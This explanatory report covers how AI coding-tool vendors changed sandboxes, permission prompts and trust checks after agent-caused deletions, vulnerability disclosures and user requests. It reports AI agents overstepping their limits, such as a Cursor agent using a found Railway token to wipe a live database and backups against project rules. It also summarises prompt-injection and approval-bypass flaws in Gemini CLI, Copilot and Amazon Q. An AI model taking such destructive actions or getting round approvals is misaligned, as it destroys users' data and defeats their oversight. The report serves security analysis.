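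Reports of deleted data continued after Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026. *How to Stop Claude Code from Deleting Your Files* (yurukusa, 2026) lists one from April about losing about 50 GB and 1,500 files. In another, auto mode approved deleting a folder that held all the keys the user needed to log in to other machines. A project to preserve historic inscriptions in Bengaluru later reported a loss after its director asked Claude Code to clear an application's cache. The CyberSec Guru attributes that loss to a mistake in the command's quotation marks.

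Anthropic cited its internal incident log, but none of these public reports, when it explained its main safeguards. The safeguard that best fits the reports is the narrow exception that stops Claude Code from automatically deleting the home directory when permission prompts are off. Wolak and the Mac user both suffered that kind of deletion, so the reports may well have prompted the exception. Confirming that would take a release note or code change that names one of the reports.

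Nor did Anthropic respond by turning the sandbox on for everyone, as gentic.news noted in April 2026.

Some users built their own protection. Yurukusa's *Claude Code Deleted a User's Entire Home Directory* describes hooks that block dangerous commands before they run. It also lists an incident in which three days of work were lost even though the project's CLAUDE.md file had told the agent not to do what it did. A hook would have enforced that rule, but a hook that looks for certain commands has the same weakness as Cursor's old denylist.

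### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to handle bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a version of the system used for testing. On the user's machine, the agent found an access token for Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live data, and the backups disappeared too. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a widely shared post that this took nine seconds.

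Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand, and Railway later recovered the data.

Several safeguards had failed to stop the deletion. The security company NeuralTrust points out that Crane had written project rules for the agent and that Cursor advertised protection against destructive actions. It also notes that nobody had tricked the agent with a prompt injection. Cursor also had a sandbox by then, but the request reached Railway, so the command must have either run outside the sandbox or had permission to use the network.

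Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the rules it had broken. He called this a confession, but an agent's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of what caused the mistake.

Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog, Abdelwahab admitted that a deletion sent through Railway's API, the interface that other programs use, took effect immediately. The API token also gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab conceded that it hadn't made the choice between them obvious.

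The same week, Railway changed the API so that every deletion now waits 48 hours. It also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would reconsider how it presents the different tokens. The evidence that the accident caused these changes is very strong, because Railway described the accident, identified the fault and said what it had changed. The speed is also believable, because Railway already had a 48-hour delay on its website and only had to extend it to the API.

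The delay suits agents better than a confirmation prompt. Programs call an API without a person present, and an agent that has decided to delete something could confirm the deletion itself. A delay works no matter who made the request, as long as somebody notices the deletion within two days.

Abdelwahab's article is also partly an advertisement. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own agent and its connection service for outside agents, which uses short-lived tokens. Abdelwahab also says the service's limited set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but that claim is too strong, since an agent can misuse a permitted tool. Railway's Guardrails feature for administrators had only two policies at the time, and neither restricted deletion.

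Cursor released Auto-review five weeks after the PocketOS accident, but only the timing links the two. The feature could have helped, because a second model can stop a request that needs the network. The obvious change for PocketOS was to stop keeping such a powerful token where an agent could find it. Repairs like that rarely become public because customers don't publish changelogs.

### Why some responses were more specific

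The cases differ most in what caused the damage and who controlled the data:

| Question | Replit | Claude Code | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent delete? | Live business records | Home directories and other files | A live database and its backups |
| What had the user told it? | To freeze the code | Varied; one project's file had forbidden the action | To follow project rules |
| What made the damage possible? | One database for testing and live use | Several different faulty commands | Immediate deletion through the API |
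| Who held the data? | Replit | The user | Railway |
| Which change has the clearest link? | Access to documentation | None established | A 48-hour delay |

Publicity probably explains why the vendors replied so quickly. Masad was answering Lemkin's public posts, and Abdelwahab began by mentioning the discussion of Crane's post on X and the forum Hacker News. But the Mac deletion also reached Hacker News and Willison's blog, so publicity alone doesn't explain why Railway's response was so specific.

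Whether the failure had a single identifiable cause seems to matter more. Railway had one kind of request that lacked a delay, and Replit had one database where it should have had two. Files disappeared in all the Claude Code reports, but the causes included a stray folder name, misplaced quotation marks and a wrong decision by the reviewing model, so fixing one would have left the others. Anthropic can write a rule to protect the home directory because almost nobody wants to delete it, but it can't write one for every folder because developers delete folders all the time.

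Controlling the hosting also helps. Replit and Railway know which database is live, can keep copies, and can introduce a delay before deletion for all customers at once. Anthropic can update Claude Code quickly, but it doesn't control the disk the files are on.

Replit and Railway both had control of the affected databases and wide publicity, so comparing them with Anthropic can't show which mattered more. Cursor is a better comparison because it was involved in the same accident as Railway and got much of the same publicity. Railway, which controlled the database, announced a specific fix within days. Cursor didn't control it, and its next major safeguard has no stated connection to the accident. This suggests that hosting matters a good deal, though Cursor may also have thought Railway was mainly at fault.

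### Whether the users were responsible

Some observers mostly blamed the users. The Stack called the Replit affair a social media storm in a "vibe-coded teacup" and suggested that Lemkin hadn't read the manual, since he had believed the agent when it said he couldn't restore his data. In the Hacker News discussion *Claude CLI deleted my home directory Wiped my whole Mac*, orliesaurus, who never lets an agent delete anything on its own, wrote that the option to skip permissions "does exactly what it says". The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blamed the PocketOS accident on the decision to give an agent access to the live system.

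The argument that users are to blame is strongest for those who turn off permission prompts, since the option has "dangerously" in its name. But so many developers use it that the vendor has to plan for the consequences, whoever is at fault.

That argument is much weaker for Replit. Richard Bird of the security company Singulr AI, quoted by CPO Magazine, said that separating test and live databases is a basic principle of software development, and criticised Replit for adding it only after 30 million people had signed up. Replit's customers may never have heard of the practice, so they are unlikely to ask whether Replit follows it. Lemkin could have read the documentation on restoring data, but Replit hadn't given that documentation to its own agent.

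At PocketOS the responsibility was more evenly divided. The Foundation's description is a little unfair to Crane, because the agent was working in the staging environment and found the token by itself. Railway had also been encouraging its customers to use coding agents, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes. But PocketOS had stored a token with access to its whole account on a machine where an agent was working, and it evidently had no recent copy of its data outside Railway, because it had to rebuild records by hand. Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, but the Mac user had no hosting company that could do the same.

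## What vulnerability reports changed in Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q

The PocketOS accident became public because the victim wrote about it. A vulnerability report usually starts in private, and most people hear about it only after the vendor has changed the product.

### From private report to product change

A researcher first reports a flaw privately to the vendor, usually agreeing not to publish it until there is a fix. The vendor's security staff then triage the report, which means they try to reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is. If they consider it serious, they pass it to the product's engineers, who write and release a fix.

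The vendor then publishes an advisory, a notice that lists the affected versions, the severity and the steps users should take. Many advisories have a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a shared public catalogue. Advisories also usually credit the people who reported the flaw. Researchers value this credit because it is often their main public reward. It also lets outsiders connect a change to a report.

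A vulnerability report can also lead to no change. In July 2025 the security company Tenable contacted GitHub about a flaw that let a project's file names influence GitHub's assistant, Copilot Chat. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, GitHub decided that this wasn't a security issue because Workspace Trust, a feature that asks whether the user trusts a project, should already cover it.

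A vulnerability report can lead to a repair or a new safeguard. A repair makes an existing safeguard work as users expected, for example by fixing an allowlist that approved commands nobody had allowed. A new safeguard adds a control for users or administrators. Repairs are much easier to trace because the advisory usually names the version that contains them, while vendors tend to announce new safeguards in ordinary release notes, often without mentioning any report.

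### Gemini CLI's first month

Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025. Two days later Tracebit, a company that sells decoy credentials for detecting intruders, reported that a malicious project could make the tool run commands the user hadn't approved and hide them from view.

Google rated the report P2 for priority and S4 for severity the same day, on scales where lower numbers are more urgent. On 23 July it raised the ratings to P1 and S1 and escalated the report to the product team. Google released the fix two days later in version 0.1.14, and Tracebit published its findings on 28 July, a date it had agreed with Google.

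The fix took 28 days, 26 of them before the escalation. Tracebit doesn't explain why Google changed the rating. Several other people independently found at least part of the flaw during that month, which may have made it harder for Google to treat the flaw as minor.

Before the fix, Gemini CLI could show a user only the harmless command they had allowed while another ran alongside it. Afterwards, it displayed the whole command and asked the user to approve the additional programs. The fix repaired existing features, the allowlist and the command display.

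In its comment to Tracebit, Google wrote that its security model centred on "robust, multi-layered sandboxing" and that anyone working without a sandbox saw a constant red warning. But Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default, and the warning was on the screen when Tracebit demonstrated the flaw. Most new users were probably relying on the permission prompts and the allowlist instead.

Tracebit also tested Codex and Claude Code, and neither appeared vulnerable. Tracebit attributed this to their more careful parsing of commands and their models' greater resistance to prompt injection. The comparison may have made Google's fix more urgent, though there is no public evidence that it did.

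Gemini CLI users had little evidence to tell whether someone had already attacked them. Tracebit found that the tool's local logs seemed to contain the user's prompts but not the model's replies or the commands it ran.

### Trusted folders and the policy engine

Besides code, a project may include settings, custom commands and connections to external tool servers. Some of these can take effect before the model proposes anything, so a permission prompt comes too late to help. Google's *Trusted Folders* describes an earlier check, in which Gemini CLI prompts the user to approve a folder before loading any of the project's configuration.

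Google expanded this check in version 0.4.0, in early September 2025. According to the changelog reproduced by NewReleases, Gemini CLI stopped loading extensions from untrusted folders and stopped connecting to the tool servers listed in them. It also disabled custom commands from those folders if the trust feature was on.

In November Google added an experimental policy engine, which lets users and administrators write detailed rules about which tool calls may run. It developed both features over the following months:

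| Date | Change | Evidence of a link to a report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | Gemini CLI ignores more of an untrusted project's configuration | None |
| 17 November 2025 | Experimental policy engine | None |
| 14 January 2026 | Folder trust set to "untrusted" by default, with finer rules for shell commands | None |
| 25 February 2026 | Users can supply their own policies, and the older allowed-tools option is deprecated | None |
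| 24 April 2026 | Trust checks and detailed allowlists also apply in unattended runs | Linked record: the advisory credits two researchers |

Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* describe the default introduced in January as a security improvement, but the company's guide to trusted folders says the whole feature is off by default. Both may be correct if "untrusted" is the status a new folder gets once someone has turned the feature on. Users who never turned it on would then not have been asked whether to trust a folder. One of the two pages may also be out of date.

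Only the April change has a documented connection to outside reports. Until then, Gemini CLI skipped some of its checks when it ran with no user present, so a hostile contribution to a project could make it run code. GitHub's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which contains Google's advisory, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Google thanked Elad Meged of Novee Security and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security for reporting it through its reward programme.

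Many teams run Gemini CLI this way, for example to review code submitted by strangers. Gemini CLI used to trust the project folder automatically in those runs. Since version 0.39.1, the team has to declare the folder trusted, as a person at the keyboard would. The flaw also affected "yolo" mode, which runs commands without prompts. Even if a team's allowlist permitted only one harmless shell command, Gemini CLI permitted every shell command in yolo mode. The policy engine now enforces the allowlist in that mode too.

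These repairs broke some customers' automation. Google warned that existing jobs would fail to load their settings until someone updated them, and that some might fail without an error message. Vendors seldom break paying customers' automation without a strong reason, and Google's reason was the two reports.

Google's release highlights have no entry for version 0.39.1. On 5 May, under version 0.41.0, Google listed "Secure Environment Loading" and described it as enforcing folder trust in unattended runs. The entry gives a code change number and an engineer's username, but doesn't mention the advisory or either researcher. None of the other entries about folder trust or the policy engine cites a report either.

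Anyone reading only the release highlights would therefore conclude that Google had thought of the April change itself. The January changes may also have come from vulnerability reports, or they may have been Google's own idea. The highlights don't show which, because Google left out the reports even when it had publicly acknowledged them elsewhere.

Google kept finding places where the trust check didn't work properly. In late July 2026, it enforced the check in the server that lets other agents work with Gemini CLI. According to Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes*, Google again corrected how the check is handled in unattended runs with version 0.64.0 on 14 October.

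### GitHub Copilot's approval settings

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. It runs in VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor, among other places. On 29 June 2025 Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, told Microsoft that Copilot's agent could change a project's settings without asking, including the setting that controlled whether it needed approval.

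According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Microsoft confirmed the flaw, said a few weeks later that it was already tracking it, and fixed it in a regular security release. The fix came out on 12 August, 44 days after Rehberger's report. But someone may have reported the flaw before him, so Microsoft could have known about it for longer.

The official records don't establish who was first. MITRE's entry in the public catalogue, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), shows that Microsoft reserved CVE-2025-53773 on 9 July, ten days after Rehberger wrote. Microsoft's advisory, also titled *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), credits Rehberger, Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and the researcher Ari Marzuk. Microsoft added one of these credits only in September. The advisory is good evidence that outside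 researchers helped bring about the repair, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

Although Rehberger demonstrated the flaw in VS Code, the advisory lists only Visual Studio 2022, a separate Microsoft product, as affected, so it doesn't identify which version of VS Code contained the fix. stack.watch's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) lists a November 2025 advisory that does name VS Code, but it concerns a different flaw, in which poor checking of the model's output let someone bypass a safeguard.

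Microsoft added safeguards to VS Code on 11 September, 30 days after the August advisory. According to Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent had to ask before editing certain sensitive files. By default, these included files in common system folders, files outside the project, and "dotfiles", which have names that begin with a dot and often hold settings. Users could change the list.

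Microsoft said it added the prompt because an agent might damage important files "accidentally or maliciously", and didn't mention Rehberger or the advisory. Rehberger had recommended a broader rule, that a person approve every edit before the agent made it, and had warned Microsoft that other configuration files posed the same danger. The new prompt closely fits that warning, and Microsoft had asked him for more information while investigating. His report probably influenced the feature, but the only public evidence is the timing and the similar subject.

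### Who can approve what in VS Code

Microsoft also introduced early settings in July for automatically approving Copilot's terminal commands. Microsoft's *July 2025 (version 1.103)* (2025) describes how the company merged the allowlist and denylist into one setting on 7 August. Cursor had dropped its denylist a couple of weeks earlier, but Microsoft kept the ability to block particular commands. It said it was rewriting the setting's description because users had been confused about how the rules matched.

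The September release went further:

- Automatic approval of terminal commands stayed off until the user explicitly chose it in the chat window.
- Organisations could control that choice on their employees' machines.
- VS Code showed which rule had approved a command, so that users could notice and correct a rule that was too broad.
- A warning appeared when the agent wanted to fetch web content with a terminal command, since such content often carries prompt injections.

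Microsoft also changed the setting at the centre of Rehberger's report, which approves every action at once. It said it had seen users turn the setting on "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences", and that some had wrongly believed they needed it before they could approve terminal commands automatically. Neither reason had to do with attackers. Microsoft gave the setting a clearer name and reset it, so everyone who wanted it had to turn it on again. The first time VS Code tried to use the setting, it showed a large warning and let the user back out.

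The warning is also useful against attackers, because it appears when the setting first takes effect and so could alert a user who hadn't turned the setting on.

All these changes affected when Copilot had to ask. None of them put its commands in a sandbox.

Microsoft was still tightening the approval rules in June 2026. Version 1.123.2 of VS Code, according to a copy of its code on GitLab, blocks automatic approval for file writes whose paths use certain shorthand. Two neighbouring releases carry the label "msrc", the usual abbreviation for the Microsoft Security Response Center. The label suggests that security reports prompted those releases, but it doesn't identify a flaw or a researcher.

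### More prompts in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Researchers found that it ran some apparently harmless commands without asking the user, and that attackers could exploit this with hostile text. AWS responded by requiring confirmation for more commands.

According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), Amazon Q began asking for confirmation on 17 July 2025 before running several commands that search for files or handle text, and on 29 July before running two network commands. On 1 August AWS made a similar change in Kiro, its code editor for working with agents, to stop hostile text from running code through the editor's settings. Kiro asks for this confirmation only in Supervised mode, not in the more independent Autopilot mode.

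Here, vulnerability reports clearly led to more permission prompts. AWS described the flaws, named the versions that fixed them, and thanked Embrace The Red, HiddenLayer and MaccariTA, the name of Marzuk's website. Each change extended an existing safeguard to commands that had been exempt. But users now see prompts for some very ordinary commands, which adds to approval fatigue.

AWS published this bulletin on 7 October, 82 days after the first change and after Rehberger had described the flaws on his blog.

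The credits also help explain why similar fixes appeared in several tools within a few weeks. Rehberger and Marzuk reported flaws to both Microsoft and AWS, and HiddenLayer had also reported one to Cursor. Shortly before publishing the Copilot flaw, Rehberger described the same kind of weakness in Amp, another agent tool. Researchers who find a weakness in one product naturally look for it in others, so two vendors can add nearly the same safeguard after hearing from the same person, without copying each other.

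### A malicious prompt in an official release

A more serious problem affected Amazon Q in July 2025. An outsider obtained an access token from the system that builds its VS Code extension and used it to add a malicious prompt, which AWS then released to users in version 1.84.0. The usual safeguards in an agent tool offer little protection when someone has tampered with the tool before release, because they rely on the tool itself being trustworthy.

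AWS changed its account of the attack. Its first bulletin, on 23 July, described an attempted code change that "did not affect any production services or end-users". Two days later, the revised *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) acknowledged that the malicious code had gone out with the extension but said that a syntax error had stopped it from executing. Wiz, a cloud security company, agrees that the attack failed because of the attacker's own mistake, but its later article *CodeBreach* maintains that the code did run on users' machines and failed because of a typo.

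The token had more access than it needed. AWS cancelled and replaced the credentials, removed the malicious code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. It told anyone who still had the old version to stop using it.

AWS also changed CodeBuild, the service that had built the extension. CodeBuild automatically compiles and tests software, sometimes including changes proposed by strangers. In a companion bulletin, AWS (2025) said it had added protections against stealing credentials from the memory of a running build. These protections have two documented origins. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported the weakness, and AWS found that the attacker had also used it.

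AWS warned that the protection was incomplete, because code that runs during a build can reach anything the build can. It strongly advised customers not to build strangers' contributions automatically. The bulletins don't mention a new requirement for a person to inspect each release of the extension, although the malicious code had entered version 1.84.0 automatically.

Some weaknesses of this kind remained after the July changes. In January 2026 AWS disclosed that Wiz had found faulty filters in four other AWS code repositories. The filters were meant to limit whose contributions could start a build. According to AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), the company fixed the main fault within 48 hours, replaced credentials and added protection to builds that hold them. It then checked all its other open-source repositories for the same mistake. Wiz had demonstrated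 the problem on one repository, but nobody had used it to harm customers.

Better control of credentials protects everyone who installs an Amazon Q update, including people who have turned off every prompt. Users don't see this protection because it adds no prompt or setting and wouldn't normally appear in the extension's changelog.

### How quickly vendors fixed the flaws

Another Amazon Q flaw let a malicious project run commands through its configuration files. SC Media reports that AWS learned of it on 20 April 2026 and released a patch on 12 May. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), published six weeks after the patch, notes that the attack worked only if the user had agreed to trust the project. AWS still treated it as a vulnerability, whereas Tenable's report about Copilot had failed partly because the vendor thought a trust check was enough. The flaws weren't identical,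 but vendors evidently disagree about how much responsibility a user accepts by clicking "trust".

| Flaw | Vendor informed | Fix released | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden commands in Gemini CLI | 27 June 2025 | 25 July 2025 | 28 |
| Approval settings in Copilot | 29 June 2025 or earlier | 12 August 2025 | At least 44 |
| Project configuration in Amazon Q | 20 April 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 22 |
| Build filters in AWS repositories | Date not given | Within 48 hours | 2 at most |
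| Unattended runs in Gemini CLI | Date not given | By 24 April 2026 | Unknown |

These numbers are a poor measure of how hard the repairs were. Google fixed the first Gemini CLI flaw two days after escalating it, so most of the delay came from triage. Microsoft included its repair in a monthly security release, which can delay a finished fix by weeks. AWS could correct the build filters immediately because they were on its own systems and customers had nothing to install.

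The count also stops when the vendor releases a fix, although users remain exposed until they install it. AWS says the affected part of Amazon Q updates automatically for most people. Gemini CLI users needed version 0.1.14 or later, and the published dates don't show how long they took to update. These cases also aren't a fair sample of all reports, since researchers are more likely to publish a timeline once there is a fix to announce. One of the Cursor reports took about five months to lead to a fix.

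## What users ask for in public issue trackers

Most people who want an agent tool to change have no vulnerability to report, so they open an issue in the vendor's public tracker, a list of bug reports and requests where anyone can reply or add a thumbs-up. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all have trackers on GitHub, which together held more than 26,000 issues by about the end of 2025. An issue is good evidence of what the user who opened it wanted, but it doesn't reliably show how many others wanted the same thing.

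### What 3,864 bug reports cover

Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, studied bugs in all three tools. They downloaded every issue labelled as a bug and closed by 12 December 2025. Two of the researchers then read each issue independently and removed duplicates, tests, and reports about abandoned features or user mistakes.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Total |
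|---|---|---|---|---|
| All issues | 14,804 | 3,883 | 7,988 | 26,675 |
| Closed issues labelled as bugs | 3,536 | 1,897 | 618 | 6,051 |
| Bugs studied | 2,343 | 1,192 | 329 | 3,864 |
| Security bugs | 37 | 22 | 7 | 66 |
| Security bugs as a share of those studied | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.7% |

The two readers agreed well about which reports to keep, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. This measure corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. To sort the bugs into types, three of the researchers read 200 reports from each tool and drew up categories, then applied them to the rest, adding more where necessary.

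Two-thirds of the bugs were ordinary failures, such as an edit that Codex displayed but never applied. Only 66, or 1.7%, were security bugs, a category that included unauthorised access, exposed data and destructive actions without proper confirmation.

The study can't show that users care little about safety features, because it omits most of the unmet demand. Zhang and colleagues set out to exclude feature requests, such as a request for a Windows sandbox. They also left out open issues, and a request usually stays open until the vendor meets or refuses it.

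The study counts each remaining report once, regardless of how many people voted for it or how much damage the bug did. A bug that briefly confused someone counts the same as one that destroyed years of files, as happened in some of the deletion reports. Removing duplicates makes sense in a study of what goes wrong, but it discards evidence of how many people had the same problem. The study also misses flaws that researchers reported privately.

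Some complaints about safety probably ended up in other categories. Zhang and colleagues attributed 145 bugs to models not following explicit instructions, and a complaint about an agent that commits code after its user told it not to could easily fit there.

In a separate analysis of causes, the researchers traced 160 bugs to permissions and security. In 133 of these, the tool lacked the access it needed or the platform's security restrictions blocked it. Only 12 involved mishandled sensitive data, and 8 involved the misuse of administrator powers. People notice immediately when a command is blocked, but they may never notice that a command had too much access. A vendor that only worked through its bug reports would therefore spend more time loosening restrictions than adding them.

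### What practitioners wanted when researchers asked

A survey can reach people who never file an issue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, then used their answers to design a survey that 115 people completed. Only the 107 who had noticed an agent asking for permission received the questions about permissions.

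| Answer | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Would never give an agent sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never give it root access | 56.1% |
| Would never let it delete files | 23.4% |
| More willing to approve a request in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| Want lasting records or audit logs | 57.9% |
| Want finer control over permissions or resources | 56.1% |
| Want to see more clearly what the agent has accessed | 45.8% |

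These figures suggest much more interest in safeguards than the 1.7% does. No default will please everyone, since 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time, while 20.6% said they approved requests by default.

The percentages are only a rough guide to developers in general. Participants volunteered, many through the researchers' contacts or social media, and more than half worked in Sweden or Brazil. They also chose from a list, and ticking a box takes little effort. Some who want a record of everything the agent did might rarely read it, since 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because they were tired, busy or overwhelmed.

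### Running Claude Code as root

Claude Code issue 263, an early one judging by its number, was about the danger of running or updating the tool as root, the account with almost unlimited power over a Mac or Linux computer. According to Zhang and colleagues, users also objected that Anthropic's setup instructions encouraged commands that change the ownership or permissions of whole folders. Running such a command as root on the wrong folder can make a computer unstable or expose important files.

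Zhang and colleagues classed this as a security bug. They don't report its vote count or Anthropic's reply, but its inclusion in their study means it was closed by December 2025.

By July 2025, Anthropic had changed its advice. A copy of its *Common installation issues* from that month recommends installing Claude Code in a folder that belongs to the user, which avoids changing the permissions of system folders, and gives recovery steps for anyone who has already changed them. User reports probably prompted the recovery steps, since a company is unlikely to write them until it hears that people need them. Issue 263 describes the same problem, which is evidence that it was one of those reports.

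By November 2026, Anthropic had said that Claude Code refuses to start on Linux or a Mac when run as root with permission prompts turned off. This mostly affects people who run the tool in a container, where root is often the default account, and Anthropic tells them to use a different account. The restriction fits the complaint, but the only evidence of a link is that they concern the same subject.

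### How Codex got a Windows sandbox

Users of Codex and Claude Code both wanted a sandbox that worked directly on Windows, and the two vendors responded differently.

Codex still had no Windows sandbox when Wiesen joined OpenAI's Codex team in September 2025. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, he recalls that Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give Codex full access and lose all oversight.

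Some complaints about prompts weren't clearly about the missing sandbox. In *Codex CLI and IDE Prompting for Approval to Edit Files*, a Windows user had chosen full access and turned approvals off, but Codex kept asking for approval. Someone replied that this looked more like a bug in recent versions than a Windows problem, so it's unclear whether the issue should count as a request for a sandbox.

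OpenAI tightened Codex's restrictions on Windows before making it more convenient to use there. In October 2025 the engineer joshka-oai (2025) proposed a change that returned Windows users to read-only mode if they had set Codex to edit their projects freely. A comment in the finished code of *feat(tui): clarify Windows auto mode requirements* explains that Codex didn't support its automatic mode directly on Windows.

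OpenAI also built an early version of the sandbox, *Windows Sandbox*, which users had to switch on. In *Help test experimental Windows sandbox*, OpenAI asked people to try it and said that Codex would need "far fewer approvals" once the sandbox was stable. It also warned that the sandbox couldn't protect folders that every account on the computer could already change.

In the replies, one person reported that a program crashed whenever Codex tried to run a command. Another thought more people would take part if the documentation explained how to turn the sandbox on. A third found that commands were running under an ordinary Windows account, outside the sandbox, because of another experimental setting. OpenAI learned from these replies how the sandbox behaved on machines its engineers didn't control, but they are almost no evidence of how many people wanted one.

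### Why Windows was difficult

macOS and Linux come with, or can easily install, tools that suit a coding agent's sandbox. Wiesen considered three Windows features and rejected them all:

- AppContainer isolates an app that knows in advance what it will need. Codex doesn't, because a developer might ask it to use almost any program.
- Windows Sandbox provides a separate, temporary desktop. Codex has to work on the developer's real project with the developer's own tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include this feature.
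- Integrity levels let Windows stop less trusted programs from changing more trusted files. To use them, OpenAI would have had to mark the project as less trusted, which would have opened it to other untrusted programs too.

OpenAI's first working design gave sandboxed commands a special identity that could write only to approved folders. It didn't need an administrator's permission, but its network limits relied on settings that programs could ignore. Wiesen considered this too weak.

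The second design runs commands under separate Windows accounts that Codex creates. The Windows firewall can block one of those accounts from the internet without cutting off the developer. Setup requires an administrator's permission and one extra program, and another program must start each command under the right account.

According to Vaughan's *Codex on Windows* (2026), OpenAI released the Codex app for Windows, with the sandbox included, on 4 March 2026. That was about six months after Wiesen joined. OpenAI kept the first design as a fallback, probably because many people can't get administrator rights on a work computer.

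Users had some effect on the details. According to Gadget Hacks' *OpenAI Codex Windows sandbox*, someone opened a GitHub issue in February complaining that the sandbox accounts could read everything in the computer's user folders. People in the thread said this had broken SSH, the program many developers use to connect to other machines. SSH rejects private keys that other accounts can read, and the new sandbox accounts could read them.

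On 26 February OpenAI removed the sandbox accounts' access to the SSH folder and a few others. The engineer cited a user's issue in the description of the change, so the record links the two. OpenAI had planned the original sandbox, but users pressed for support on another platform and got their keys excluded from the sandbox's access.

### The same request in Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Code's sandbox for Mac and Linux in October 2025. Its guides from November 2025 and May 2026 both listed Windows support as planned. By October 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox on native Windows, and the documentation from 19 November still lists native Windows as unsupported.

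| Period | Codex on native Windows | Claude Code on native Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | No sandbox in September; read-only restriction proposed in October | No sandbox; support planned in November |
| Spring 2026 | Sandbox released on 4 March | No sandbox; support still planned in May |
| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI adds another way to run the sandbox | No sandbox as of 19 November |

Anthropic advises Windows users who want isolation to run Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows. WSL2 works well for projects that can run entirely in Linux, but less well for those that depend on Windows programs. In May 2026, commands inside Claude Code's sandbox couldn't start Windows programs. By October, users could allow them to, but only with a setting that also opened other connections between the sandbox and the rest of the system.

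Some people have worked hard to make the workaround usable. Lanc AI describes long hangs when working on a Windows project through WSL2, and offers two installers that keep the files in Linux and share them with Windows. The setup is designed to work with Unity, a program for making video games. A developer who needs this much setup might reasonably decide to do without the sandbox.

Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* reports that the open-source component behind Claude Code's sandbox has an alpha (early test) version for Windows. Anthropic hasn't yet made this version part of Claude Code's supported sandbox.

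### Why the outcomes differed

The comparison is useful because the two groups of users wanted nearly the same thing. It is imperfect because there is no reliable count of demand in either group, and one may have been much larger or louder.

The engineering work involved explains some of the delay, because neither company could simply reuse its Mac or Linux sandbox. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI did the work and Anthropic hadn't by November 2026. OpenAI could have left its users with WSL2 too, where Codex's Linux sandbox works.

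Anthropic was still developing for Windows. In spring 2026 it made Claude Code work there without Git Bash, a separate program that runs Linux-style commands. Willison noted in May that Anthropic ran Cowork, its agent for general office work, inside a full virtual machine on Windows. So the company was willing to build strong isolation for Windows users of another product. A virtual machine would have suited Claude Code less well, for the same reason that Wiesen rejected Windows Sandbox.

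Both vendors had reasons to court corporate customers, so those customers alone don't explain why the vendors' tools differ. OpenAI's *Windows* explains how administrators can distribute the Codex app across a company. In *Anthropic Claude for Desktop MSIX App*, Kumar (2026) asked Patch My PC, which sells software for managing company computers, to help install Anthropic's Claude desktop app. The request's 421 votes show that many IT departments wanted Claude on Windows, but not that they wanted a sandbox for Claude Code.

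Claude Code won't run on native Windows for companies that require a sandbox and turn on the setting that makes the tool exit when its sandbox can't start. These companies may have complained to Anthropic privately, but there was still no supported Windows sandbox by mid-November.

The best explanation is probably that Codex relies on its sandbox more than Claude Code does. Codex needs the sandbox to let the agent work without constant prompts, so normal use was much worse on Windows without it. In Claude Code the sandbox is optional, and Anthropic could offer Windows users auto mode instead. A Windows sandbox was therefore more urgent for OpenAI, even if users asked both companies for it equally often.

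This explanation also fits what OpenAI did next. It kept working on the Windows sandbox after meeting the original request, and Navigara's record of code changes shows that it was adding another way to run the sandbox in September 2026.

### Approvals that last

People tired of approval prompts often want a tool to remember their answer, but it is hard to decide what they have agreed to. A developer who approves a test command might mean this run, every run today, or every run in this project, even after someone else has changed the tests.

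Since February 2026, Google has let Gemini CLI users add their own lasting rules to the policy engine. This meets part of the demand for persistent approvals, though writing a rule takes more careful thought than clicking a button marked "always allow". Google's release notes don't tie the change to a user's request, so the timing is at best the only evidence that such requests influenced it.

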